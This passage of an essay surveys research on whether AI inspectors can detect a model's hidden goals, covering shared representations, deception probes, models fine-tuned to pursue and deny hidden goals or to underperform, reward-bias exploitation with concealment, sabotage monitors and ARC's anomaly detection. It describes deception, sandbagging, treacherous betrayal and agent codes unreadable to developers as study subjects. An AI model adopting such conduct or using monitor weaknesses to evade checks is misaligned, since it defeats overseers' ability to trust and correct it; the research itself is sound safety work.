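Different cases can hold for different concepts in the same model. A model might share "cat" with people and other models, share some fact about how text splits into tokens only with other language models, and have a few quirks of its own. The bottleneck argument works only if the third case holds for the features on which the model's goals depend. In a fourth possible case, which would count against using a machine as the inspector, the subject model shares a concept with people but not with the inspector. Language models learn from human writing, so a person might understand a chatbot's concept of embarrassment better than an AI trained mainly on protein data would.

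### When one agent's concepts are a function of another's

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued for something close to the first case. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes certain summaries more useful than others, and that most capable minds will learn them. For example, the temperature of a pan of water contains nearly everything that can be learned about one part of the water from a distant part, so it is possible to predict how the water will behave without tracking every molecule.

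Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. A latent variable is something an agent does not observe but infers in order to explain what it does observe. Suppose Alice and Bob both observe X₁ and X₂, the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with a different one, Λ_B. The theorem makes two assumptions:

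1. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
2. Each latent variable mediates between the observations. Once an agent knows its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also meets a redundancy condition, that either observation alone is enough to work out its value: Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Either part of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one part give almost no information about the details of the other.

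If Λ_A is natural, then it is a function of Λ_B, whatever variable Bob uses. Once we know the value of Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by assumption (2), so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Λ_A is then a function of Bob's latent only if Alice can determine Λ_A from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂, so only natural latents come with this guarantee.

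The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips of that coin. The two answers usually agree, and seeing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who explains the flips by the coin's bias can work out Carol's answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

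The theorem applies equally to people and machines. If a model's goal concerns natural latents, people who predict the relevant parts of the world equally well already have variables that determine those latents. If the goal concerns something else, the theorem doesn't guarantee that another machine has such variables either. But assumption (1) still allows the third case. Two AIs might both predict protein structures, or the next token of a text, far better than people can. The guarantee could then hold between the two machines but not between them and people.

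The result also guarantees only that a translation exists. The function that turns Bob's variable into Alice's could be very hard to find, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations, and real networks only approximate ideal reasoners who agree on every probability. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained models share concepts.

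### How similar are trained networks?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations. They scored pairs of models by how many of these neighbours the two shared, and stronger language models tended to score higher with vision models.

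The scores were low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with one vision model and one language model and found an overlap of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Part of the apparent convergence also came from model size, for two reasons identified in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). With only 1,024 items, activations with more dimensions look more similar by chance on measures that compare all the distances between items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score.

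To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. They took τ, a score that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time, as the new zero:

calibrated score = max( (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

For example, a raw score *s* of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by a common method that compares all the distances at once, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. So they proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models come to represent the same things as close to each other,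 but not at the same distances.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement extends to fine detail. When they increased the number of possible neighbours from about a thousand to 15 million, the overlap between the vision and language models' nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may both have another car as their nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

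Two models of the same kind agreed much better, with an overlap that stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Six language models from different families also ordered the distances between items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

This dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree partly because they set different standards for a match. The ten nearest neighbours lie closer together in a larger collection, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from using a stricter test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise found, across 204 pairs, that agreement weakened as the required match became stricter. Shi and colleagues also show that correcting for the best-layer search can itself remove a trend. For one family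 of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), but the trend stayed positive when they compared fixed layers.

Someone checking for dangerous goals needs to make fine distinctions. Almost any model would represent "help the user" and "make the user feel helped" similarly, and an inspector that could only identify a goal approximately would miss the difference. The close agreement between language models is therefore encouraging for using machines to inspect them. But those models all learned from text that people wrote, and the comparison did not include people, so it doesn't show whether the first case or the third applies.

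### Translating without a dictionary

If two models organise texts in similar ways, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's using only how the vectors are arranged. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole passage. Their method, vec2vec, uses a million vectors from each model, drawn from different passages, so it has no examples of the same text represented by both models.

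The translator converts each vector into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Its training has three main parts:

- A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that goes to the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

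Jha and colleagues then translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether the closest vector to each translation, among up to 8,192 candidates, was the other model's vector for the same passage. The table gives the range of results across pairs of models. Each model was built on one of a few older networks, such as BERT.

| Pairs of models | Questions and Wikipedia text, untranslated | The same text, translated | Medical records, translated |
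|---|---|---|---|
| Built on different older networks | 0% | 82–100% | 1–60% |
| Built on the same older network | 99–100% | 99–100% | 46–100% |

The top row supports premise (4), because a machine can learn to relate an unfamiliar model's variables to its own without human labels. An inspector that could run the subject model would have an easier task, since it could give both models the same text. But the poorer results on medical records show that a translation may fail on material unlike its training data, and unusual situations matter most to an inspector. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training the translator was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. And embeddings mainly summarise what a text is about, so these results don't show that translation would preserve a goal.

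Steering experiments are more relevant to goals because they test whether a direction from one model still changes behaviour in another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) took steering directions from the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and converted them for the eight-billion version. The converted directions usually had a similar effect to the larger model's own. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with directions from a smaller one. Converting a direction's strengths on a dictionary of sparse-autoencoder features worked better than converting the raw direction.

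The transfer can also fail almost completely. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used directions from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make the nine-billion-parameter version answer in other languages. The transferred directions worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages but hardly at all for others. An inspector that relied on transferred directions would have to test each one.

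The models in each pair were also related. Meta derived its smallest Llama 3 models from an eight-billion-parameter one, and Google trained both of these Gemma 2 models to imitate a larger model's predictions. The experiments show that concepts can carry over within a family, but they are weaker evidence that concepts carry over between AIs from rival developers.

### Do machines share what people lack?

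The most direct test of the third case is to find the features that many networks share and see whether people share them too. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they reduced the similarities between photographs to 50 dimensions and scored every photograph on each one. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

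Next, they showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension and asked what the photographs had in common. People found no pattern 78% of the time for the dimensions most specific to one model, but only 4% of the time for the most widely shared dimensions. Most of these shared dimensions grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food.

The more widely shared dimensions also better predicted which of three photographs people had picked as the odd one out in a separate data set. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted the choice 42% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Models with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted activity in the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects.

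This suggests that concepts mostly fall under the first two cases. People tend to understand the concepts that a vision model shares with other models, and those they can't make sense of tend to be missing from other models too. If goals followed the same pattern, a machine inspector would gain little from its own concepts. But the unshared dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as the shared ones did, so a model can depend heavily on features unfamiliar to both people and other machines.

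Mahner and colleagues warn that their models were mostly built for tasks people find useful, and their photographs show everyday objects. Both choices favour human concepts. Their method also can't recover features that overlap in the same activations. Extending the result to an AI agent that has learned to negotiate or to exploit its own scoring system would be risky.

Other work suggests that vision models can agree with each other on different pictures than human brains do. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measured which pictures different vision models represent most consistently, and did the same for regions of the human visual cortex. The two sets of scores had little correlation, even for the regions most involved in recognising objects. This does not show that the models share a concept people lack.

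Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer an explanation that fits both results. They borrow the term *Umwelt* from biology, where it means the part of the world an animal can sense and has reason to care about. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers because those patterns help them find food, and a bigger brain would not give a bee human concepts. On this view, two systems share concepts where their senses, tasks and resources overlap, and they are not converging on a single best picture of reality.

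If they are right, we should look for the third case where language models face demands that people don't. The models all read text as tokens, and many learn from automated graders. The odd synonym "lack", which worked on both Gemma and Gemini, may be a small example, but both models come from Google and may share the association for that reason.

### Close relatives

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows how much common origins can matter. The researchers told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only those numbers. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies passed through numbers in the same way, even after the researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

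The trait generally failed to transfer when the two models had different starting weights, so the numbers can't simply have contained a code for owls that any capable reader could learn. A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change Δ in its weights. Its outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student with the original weights has the same *J*. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step. To compare this with the teacher's change, we take the dot product:

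Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If their outputs differ at all, the student moves towards the teacher. A student that started from a different point has a different table of sensitivities, so the result could be positive or negative.

Subliminal learning transmits a trait to the student but doesn't teach it what the trait is. Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not reliably detect the trait by reading the numbers. An inspector that trained a copy of itself on a related model's outputs might produce a second model with the same unknown goal.

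Direct reading seems easier between related models, though. In the vec2vec results, models built on the same older network matched almost perfectly without any translation, presumably because they had kept much of its coordinate system. This is also a reason to build activation oracles as fine-tuned copies of the subject model. But a related model can also share the subject's blind spots. Among the oracles that read models with hidden words, those trained on a copy with the same hidden word were the worst at naming it.

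Developers can use related models to inspect their own models. If two AIs from different companies wanted to check each other's goals before a deal, each would usually lack access to a model related to the other. Each side could provide one, but then each would have to trust an inspector that the other had built.

### Agents trained together

Two models with different origins might still learn to understand each other if they trained together. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that representations without a human counterpart could spread among interacting agents and become stable, while people see only part of this in the agents' messages. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes a similar possibility in a hypothetical scenario about agents that run an electricity grid.

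Small experiments have produced such codes for years. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained two agents to bargain in English over a set of objects. When both agents kept learning from their negotiations with each other, their language drifted away from English, so the researchers held one agent fixed. The garbled descriptions in early runs of the natural language autoencoder arose in much the same way.

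*How Agents See Things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) examined two agents that had learned to communicate about pictures. One agent saw a pair of pictures and sent a symbol, which the other had to use to pick the right picture. The agents' internal representations became almost perfectly aligned with each other, but did not capture what kinds of objects the pictures showed. The agents could even play the game with pictures of random noise. They converged with each other but not with people, because their training required them to agree with each other but not to use human categories.

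People could probably have worked out what these agents were tracking, since the tasks were simple. The form of the code also depended on the conditions. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues found that agents with a large vocabulary gave each object its own symbol. When the researchers restricted the vocabulary and one agent's memory, the agents developed separate symbols for properties such as colour and shape, which were much easier for people to read.

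An inspector trained alongside its subject model might therefore be better able to interpret the subject's concepts than one trained separately. But joint training could change the subject's concepts as well as the inspector's, and a code that helped the inspector read the subject would also let the two communicate in a way their developers could not follow.

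## How a machine inspector could work without naming what it finds

Even if an inspector can relate a subject model's variables to its own, through shared concepts, a learned translation or joint training, it still has to use them to judge the model's goals. It could do this by mapping activations or weights directly to a number or an alarm, without describing its findings in words. Several methods already work this way, and human concepts enter each of them at a different point.

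### A score and a threshold

The simplest of these methods is the probe. As Barez and colleagues recount, probes became popular in the years before 2020, when researchers used them to ask whether activations contained information such as the length of a sentence or its grammar. A safety team can use the same tool as an alarm. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the usual formula for a deception probe:

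P(deceptive | *h*) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a direction learned from labelled examples, *b* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For the toy activation *h* = (3, 4, 1), with *w* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *b* = −4, the sum *w*·*h* + *b* is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The monitor raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold someone has chosen. It would do so here at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

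Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. AUROC can hide how much the probe's detection rate depends on the threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If an agent took 10,000 harmless turns a day, the probe would raise 200 false alarms at the first setting and 100 at the second, so halving the false alarms would reduce the number of cases caught by two-thirds.

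The researchers also ran that probe on a different model from the one that did the falsifying. The agent was a Gemini model, but they replayed its transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The probe could therefore detect only what a reader of the transcripts could in principle detect.

A probe's label can cover many different things inside a model. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but exceeded 90% accuracy on larger models trained to reason. The researchers then repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations and looked for another. They found about 20 directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.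 A machine can weigh these directions differently in its verdict without working out how they differ in meaning, even if a person might label them all "deception". However, some of the directions may only track things that tend to accompany deception, and the probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Lies that no transcript shows

A probe is most useful to an inspector if it can detect something that isn't in the text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes mainly on lies that anyone can spot by reading the conversation, such as a false report of what a tool returned, then tested them on lies that no reader could spot.

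They avoided defining deception, which usually involves an intention, and looked for statements that the model believes to be false. They counted a model as believing something in any of three cases:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it.
- The model states it when nothing in the prompt encourages it to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

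Their training set has 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood of this kind. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a one-word reply. When testing a probe, the researchers often inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's reply and took the difference between the two scores, which cancels whatever the rest of the conversation adds to both scores.

The test closest to inferring a goal used eight versions of the model Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The researchers asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial was a lie from one version and true from another. They also removed the models' written reasoning. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five versions, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for the last, which was trained to underperform at mathematics.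 That version's AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example.

A related limit appeared in one of the successful cases, where the researchers had trained a model to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, at a 2% false-alarm rate, when the prompt described a business customer, but only 2% of them when it described a free user, although the weights were identical. This kind of probe may have nothing to detect when a goal is inactive in the current conversation.

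There are two other reasons to be cautious about the hidden-goal results. The researchers also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the admitting and denying replies, and this simple measure did about as well as the most complex probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8%. An earlier team, which had made seven of the eight models, had found probes ineffective at this task.

The case for probes is stronger for catching sabotage by AI agents. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger when false alarms were held to 1%. At that threshold, on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3, at a small fraction of the cost.

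These probes depend on human concepts for their labels, which require a human idea of a false statement, and for the question put to the model. The verdict doesn't describe what the model wants, so a probe could in principle flag a denial as false even if nobody had words for the goal behind it.

### Networks that read weights

Activations exist only for inputs that someone has run through the model. If the model has a trigger that nobody knows about, an inspector may never see the activations that the trigger causes. The weights are available without running any input, so an inspector that could read them would not have to find the trigger first.

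Some researchers have trained networks to predict facts about another network from its weights. *W2T* (2026) cites work from 2020 that recovered a network's accuracy and some properties of the classes it recognises. The networks studied were small image classifiers, which a laboratory can train by the thousand as examples. Language models have billions of weights, and nobody could afford to train thousands of these models from scratch for this purpose.

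Fine-tuning offers a way round this, because researchers can read only the changes that it makes. In a popular method called LoRA, a developer leaves a large table of weights *W* as it is and learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is the change:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Developers have published large collections of these small files, and *W2T* studies how to read them directly. Very different files can describe the same change, because for any invertible table *G*, the pair *BG* and *G*⁻¹*A* has the same product as *B* and *A*. A reader has to learn to ignore such differences or first convert every file to a standard form.

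Reading the changes could reveal what fine-tuning added to a model, but it would miss a goal the model acquired earlier, which would be in *W*. The properties that weight readers have recovered so far are also much simpler than goals. To train a reader to predict a classifier's accuracy, researchers can get the correct label for every training example by running the classifier. To train a reader of goals, they would need many fine-tuned models with known goals, and Hollinsworth and colleagues had eight.

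### Explanations written for a machine

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, describes a more ambitious plan in its 2025 post *Competing with sampling*. ARC expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand fully. It proposes to explain them in a formal language that an algorithm can read. An explanation could be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people.

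The algorithm is meant to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a detector *C* returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The rate of catastrophe is then the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over the inputs *x* that the model *M* will receive. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but if the true rate is one in 10¹⁸, it takes about 10¹⁸ runs to see one.

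Now suppose the internals show that *C* returns 1 only when three independent conditions hold at the same time, and that each holds for about one input in a million. The algorithm can estimate the rate of each condition separately and multiply them:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

This takes roughly three million runs. People can understand this example, but ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated.

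ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that knowledge of structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. For a network with weights θ, there should be an explanation π, of at most roughly the same length as θ, that lets an algorithm *G* estimate the network's average output with

(*G*(θ, π, ε) − average output)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Sampling achieves this accuracy in the same time. As it stands, the condition is too easy to meet, because π could simply state the average. ARC therefore requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

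The algorithm must also derive its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose it tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time, but the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. ARC's algorithm should count the 100 inputs it has checked but still assume an average of 0 for the others, because it has no explanation for why they would behave the same way. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the algorithm needs before it can give the right answer.

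*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a program that would monitor a model's training, detect structure as it formed, and pass it to the estimator as advice. The estimator would calculate the chance of catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model to lower that chance. Nobody would have to see a catastrophe first or read the advice. The detector *C* would still depend on human concepts, since someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. ARC suggests building *C* from a team of language models that investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious.

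### Behaviour with an unusual reason

ARC also hopes to use explanations to notice when a model does a familiar thing for a new reason. The standard example, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. The method has four steps:

1. People collect cases in which they are confident that the cameras show the diamond because it is there.
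2. An algorithm finds an explanation, in terms of the model's internals, of why the cameras keep showing the diamond in these cases.
3. In each new case, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation still accounts for what the cameras show.
4. If it doesn't, the algorithm raises an alarm.

If the AI lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture, the picture looks normal but has an unusual cause. The algorithm can flag that cause without any concept of theft or tampering. People only have to judge that the original cases were good, so this method needs the fewest human concepts.

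A common objection is that harmless events can have unusual causes too. If the vault floods for the first time and the AI moves the diamond to a higher shelf, the old explanation no longer fits, and the algorithm may raise an alarm. If it did this in every new situation, people would soon ignore the alarms. To avoid this, someone would have to specify which differences matter, which would reintroduce human concepts.

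Another objection is more serious for inferring goals. Suppose a model behaves well in training because good behaviour will eventually win it more power, and later betrays its developers because betrayal serves that aim better. Described generally, its reason is the same in both cases, so there may be no anomaly to detect. Describing it more narrowly would catch the betrayal but also produce more false alarms about floods. The method works best for a model that changes what it is doing, and less well for one that had the wrong goal from the start.

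It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. ARC admitted in its original account of the method that it had no adequate definition, and the matching sampling principle is partly an attempt to set a standard without one. Explaining an agent's success may also require facts about the world, such as what a search engine returns, that an algorithm cannot derive from the weights.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) identifies two hypotheses behind the programme. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so a search process could explain what training produces. He considers this less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.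 Cryptographic results also imply that some hidden behaviour would escape any efficient inspector, whatever concepts it used.

### Results so far

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its clearest success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method for simple networks with random weights. The method starts from summary statistics of the inputs, such as their means and correlations, and works out how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate the probability of some events, with errors under 30%, that were 100 times too rare for sampling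 to detect with a similar amount of arithmetic. The programs often run slower than sampling, since ARC has not tried to optimise them for real hardware.

The method depends on the weights being random. Training creates specific relationships between units that these statistics leave out, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to need extra advice about which ones to track. ARC's results on trained networks are much more modest. *AlgZoo* presents a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each and describes three that ARC's researchers studied closely. They fully understand the smallest but not the largest.

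*Low probability estimation* summarises another set of experiments, on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that looked at the internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling did, but methods that chose test inputs more cleverly did better still. Simpler anomaly detectors, which don't require a full explanation, can already run on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors that look for activations substantially different from those in a trusted training environment. Some worked well on some tasks, but not on all of them.

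### An auditing contest

None of these methods requires an inspector to put its findings into words. But one experiment with the natural language autoencoder seems to show that words help even a machine inspector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective and compared how often the agents uncovered the objective with different tools.

The model came from an earlier study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which three of four human teams found the objective. Its creators had trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the automated graders used in training. The graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it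 was doing so.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use other tools. An investigation succeeded if the final report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

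| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the verbalizer | Effect of sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of investigations, against less than 3% without it | No reliable benefit |
| Only the early data, including the invented documents | No benefit, since searching the data already worked well | No reliable benefit |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable benefit |

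The percentages in the top row come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which calls the game a toy model of misalignment and advises caution about the results. The verbalizer mainly helped agents connect odd habits to a common cause and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. The choice of layer also mattered, because verbalizers trained on a later layer named specific biases but did not mention reward models.

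The sparse autoencoder features pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the idea of exploiting a grader. In earlier work, features helped agents find the objective only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. This time, the researchers trained both tools on general data.

The comparison is weaker evidence against wordless inspection than it appears. The investigator was a language model trained on human text, and it presumably used a dictionary feature by reading a label or the passages that activated it. If so, both methods gave the investigator words, and the one that produced whole sentences did better.

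The verbalizer also had an advantage unrelated to language. It started as a copy of the subject model and so had implicit knowledge of the invented paper, whereas the autoencoder had to learn its dictionary from data that never mentioned the paper. An inspector that started from the same copy but produced numbers might have done as well. The planted objective also came from English documents, and the rubric required an English description of it, so an inspector that could predict every suspicious recipe but couldn't describe the objective would have failed.

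The result is therefore better evidence about today's readers than about machine readers in general. The secret-word experiments showed that some of today's readers take in information that they lose when they write an answer. A fairer test would train two inspectors from the same copy of the subject model. One would pass its findings to the part that makes the decision as a short English text, and the other would pass them as a list of numbers of the same size in bits. Researchers would then score both on predicting what the subject does when something blocks its usual route to a goal. If the inspector using numbers did better, the difference would measure how much accuracy was lost by putting the findings into English.

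### Where the labels come from

To learn to recognise hostile goals, an inspector needs examples of models whose goals someone already knows. People usually know a model's goal because they planted it from a written description or because the model's behaviour revealed it. An inspector that learned only from these examples might recognise only the kinds of hostility people can already describe. Even if it used no words during an inspection, its training could still limit it to human concepts. This objection applies to probes, weight readers and any larger network trained for the same purpose.

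The best evidence against it comes from the lie-detection experiments, where probes trained on visible lies also detected hidden ones. Labelled examples can therefore teach a detector to recognise cases that people could not have labelled by reading them. But the new cases were still lies, so the probes were applying a human concept to new examples, not finding a kind of hostility for which people have no concept.

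Lie detection could still help with such a goal indirectly. An inspector could ask a model whether it was pursuing any undisclosed goal and check whether a denial was honest, without anyone having to describe the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked about specific goals, so their results don't show whether such an open question would work. The method would fail for any goal that the model did not recognise as its own, as may have happened with the model trained to underperform at mathematics.

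Researchers could also create training examples whose goals have exact labels but no human description. They might choose an unnamed feature in a fixed network, such as entry 2,917, and fine-tune many models to produce whatever text activates it most strongly. A computer could check how well each model succeeded, and the label would be "2,917". The word that made Gemma write answers to which Gemini assigns high probability was a small step in this direction. If an inspector learned to identify thousands of such goals and then correctly identified new ones, that would show it wasn't limited to goals people can describe. But goals that researchers plant by fine-tuning may look different inside a model from goals that develop over a long training run, so success on one kind would not guarantee success on the other.

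Such an inspector would identify goals but not which ones were hostile. To find the hostile ones, people could label outcomes instead of goals. The inspector would predict what the subject model would bring about in various situations, and people, or a detector like ARC's *C*, would evaluate those outcomes. Someone who couldn't describe what 2,917 tracks might still recognise that a model pursuing it would shut down a hospital's power supply. Judging outcomes is harder when the harm comes years later or when each step towards it looks harmless. People would then need to know the purpose of the steps, which the inspector might be unable to convey.

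## Whether every reader needs a compressed account

Methods that avoid English still produce summaries. A probe, for example, reduces thousands of numbers to one score. The machine-readable explanations that ARC hopes for would have to cover every input the network could receive, yet they would be at most about as long as the network. So a machine inspector that skips the English summary may still depend on another one.

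### Why an inspector has to generalise

The counterargument has four steps.

1. A model has too many possible inputs for anyone to run. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of a thousand tokens.
2. An inspector that wants to know what the model will do in general therefore has to judge cases it hasn't run. It must do so from some finite account, such as a theory, a set of notes or its own weights.
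3. A finite account can be right about those cases, other than by luck, only if they follow some regularity and the account makes use of it.
4. Using a regularity to cover many cases in a short space is compression.

Testing a random sample of inputs doesn't avoid step 3. An inspector that runs a million inputs and finds nothing wrong still has to assume that later inputs will resemble those it ran.

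As it stands, the argument proves less than it seems to. The model's weights are already an account of what the model does on every input, and a terabyte of weights is tiny compared with a list of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses. An inspector with a copy of the subject model therefore has a compressed account from the start. But the inspector can get answers from the copy only by running it on one input at a time, so a question about all inputs is as hard as before. The inspector needs an account that is short and also takes little computation to use, so that it can work out the facts it wants without running every case.

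### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding consists of compression. On this view, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate but shorter representation. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the rest.

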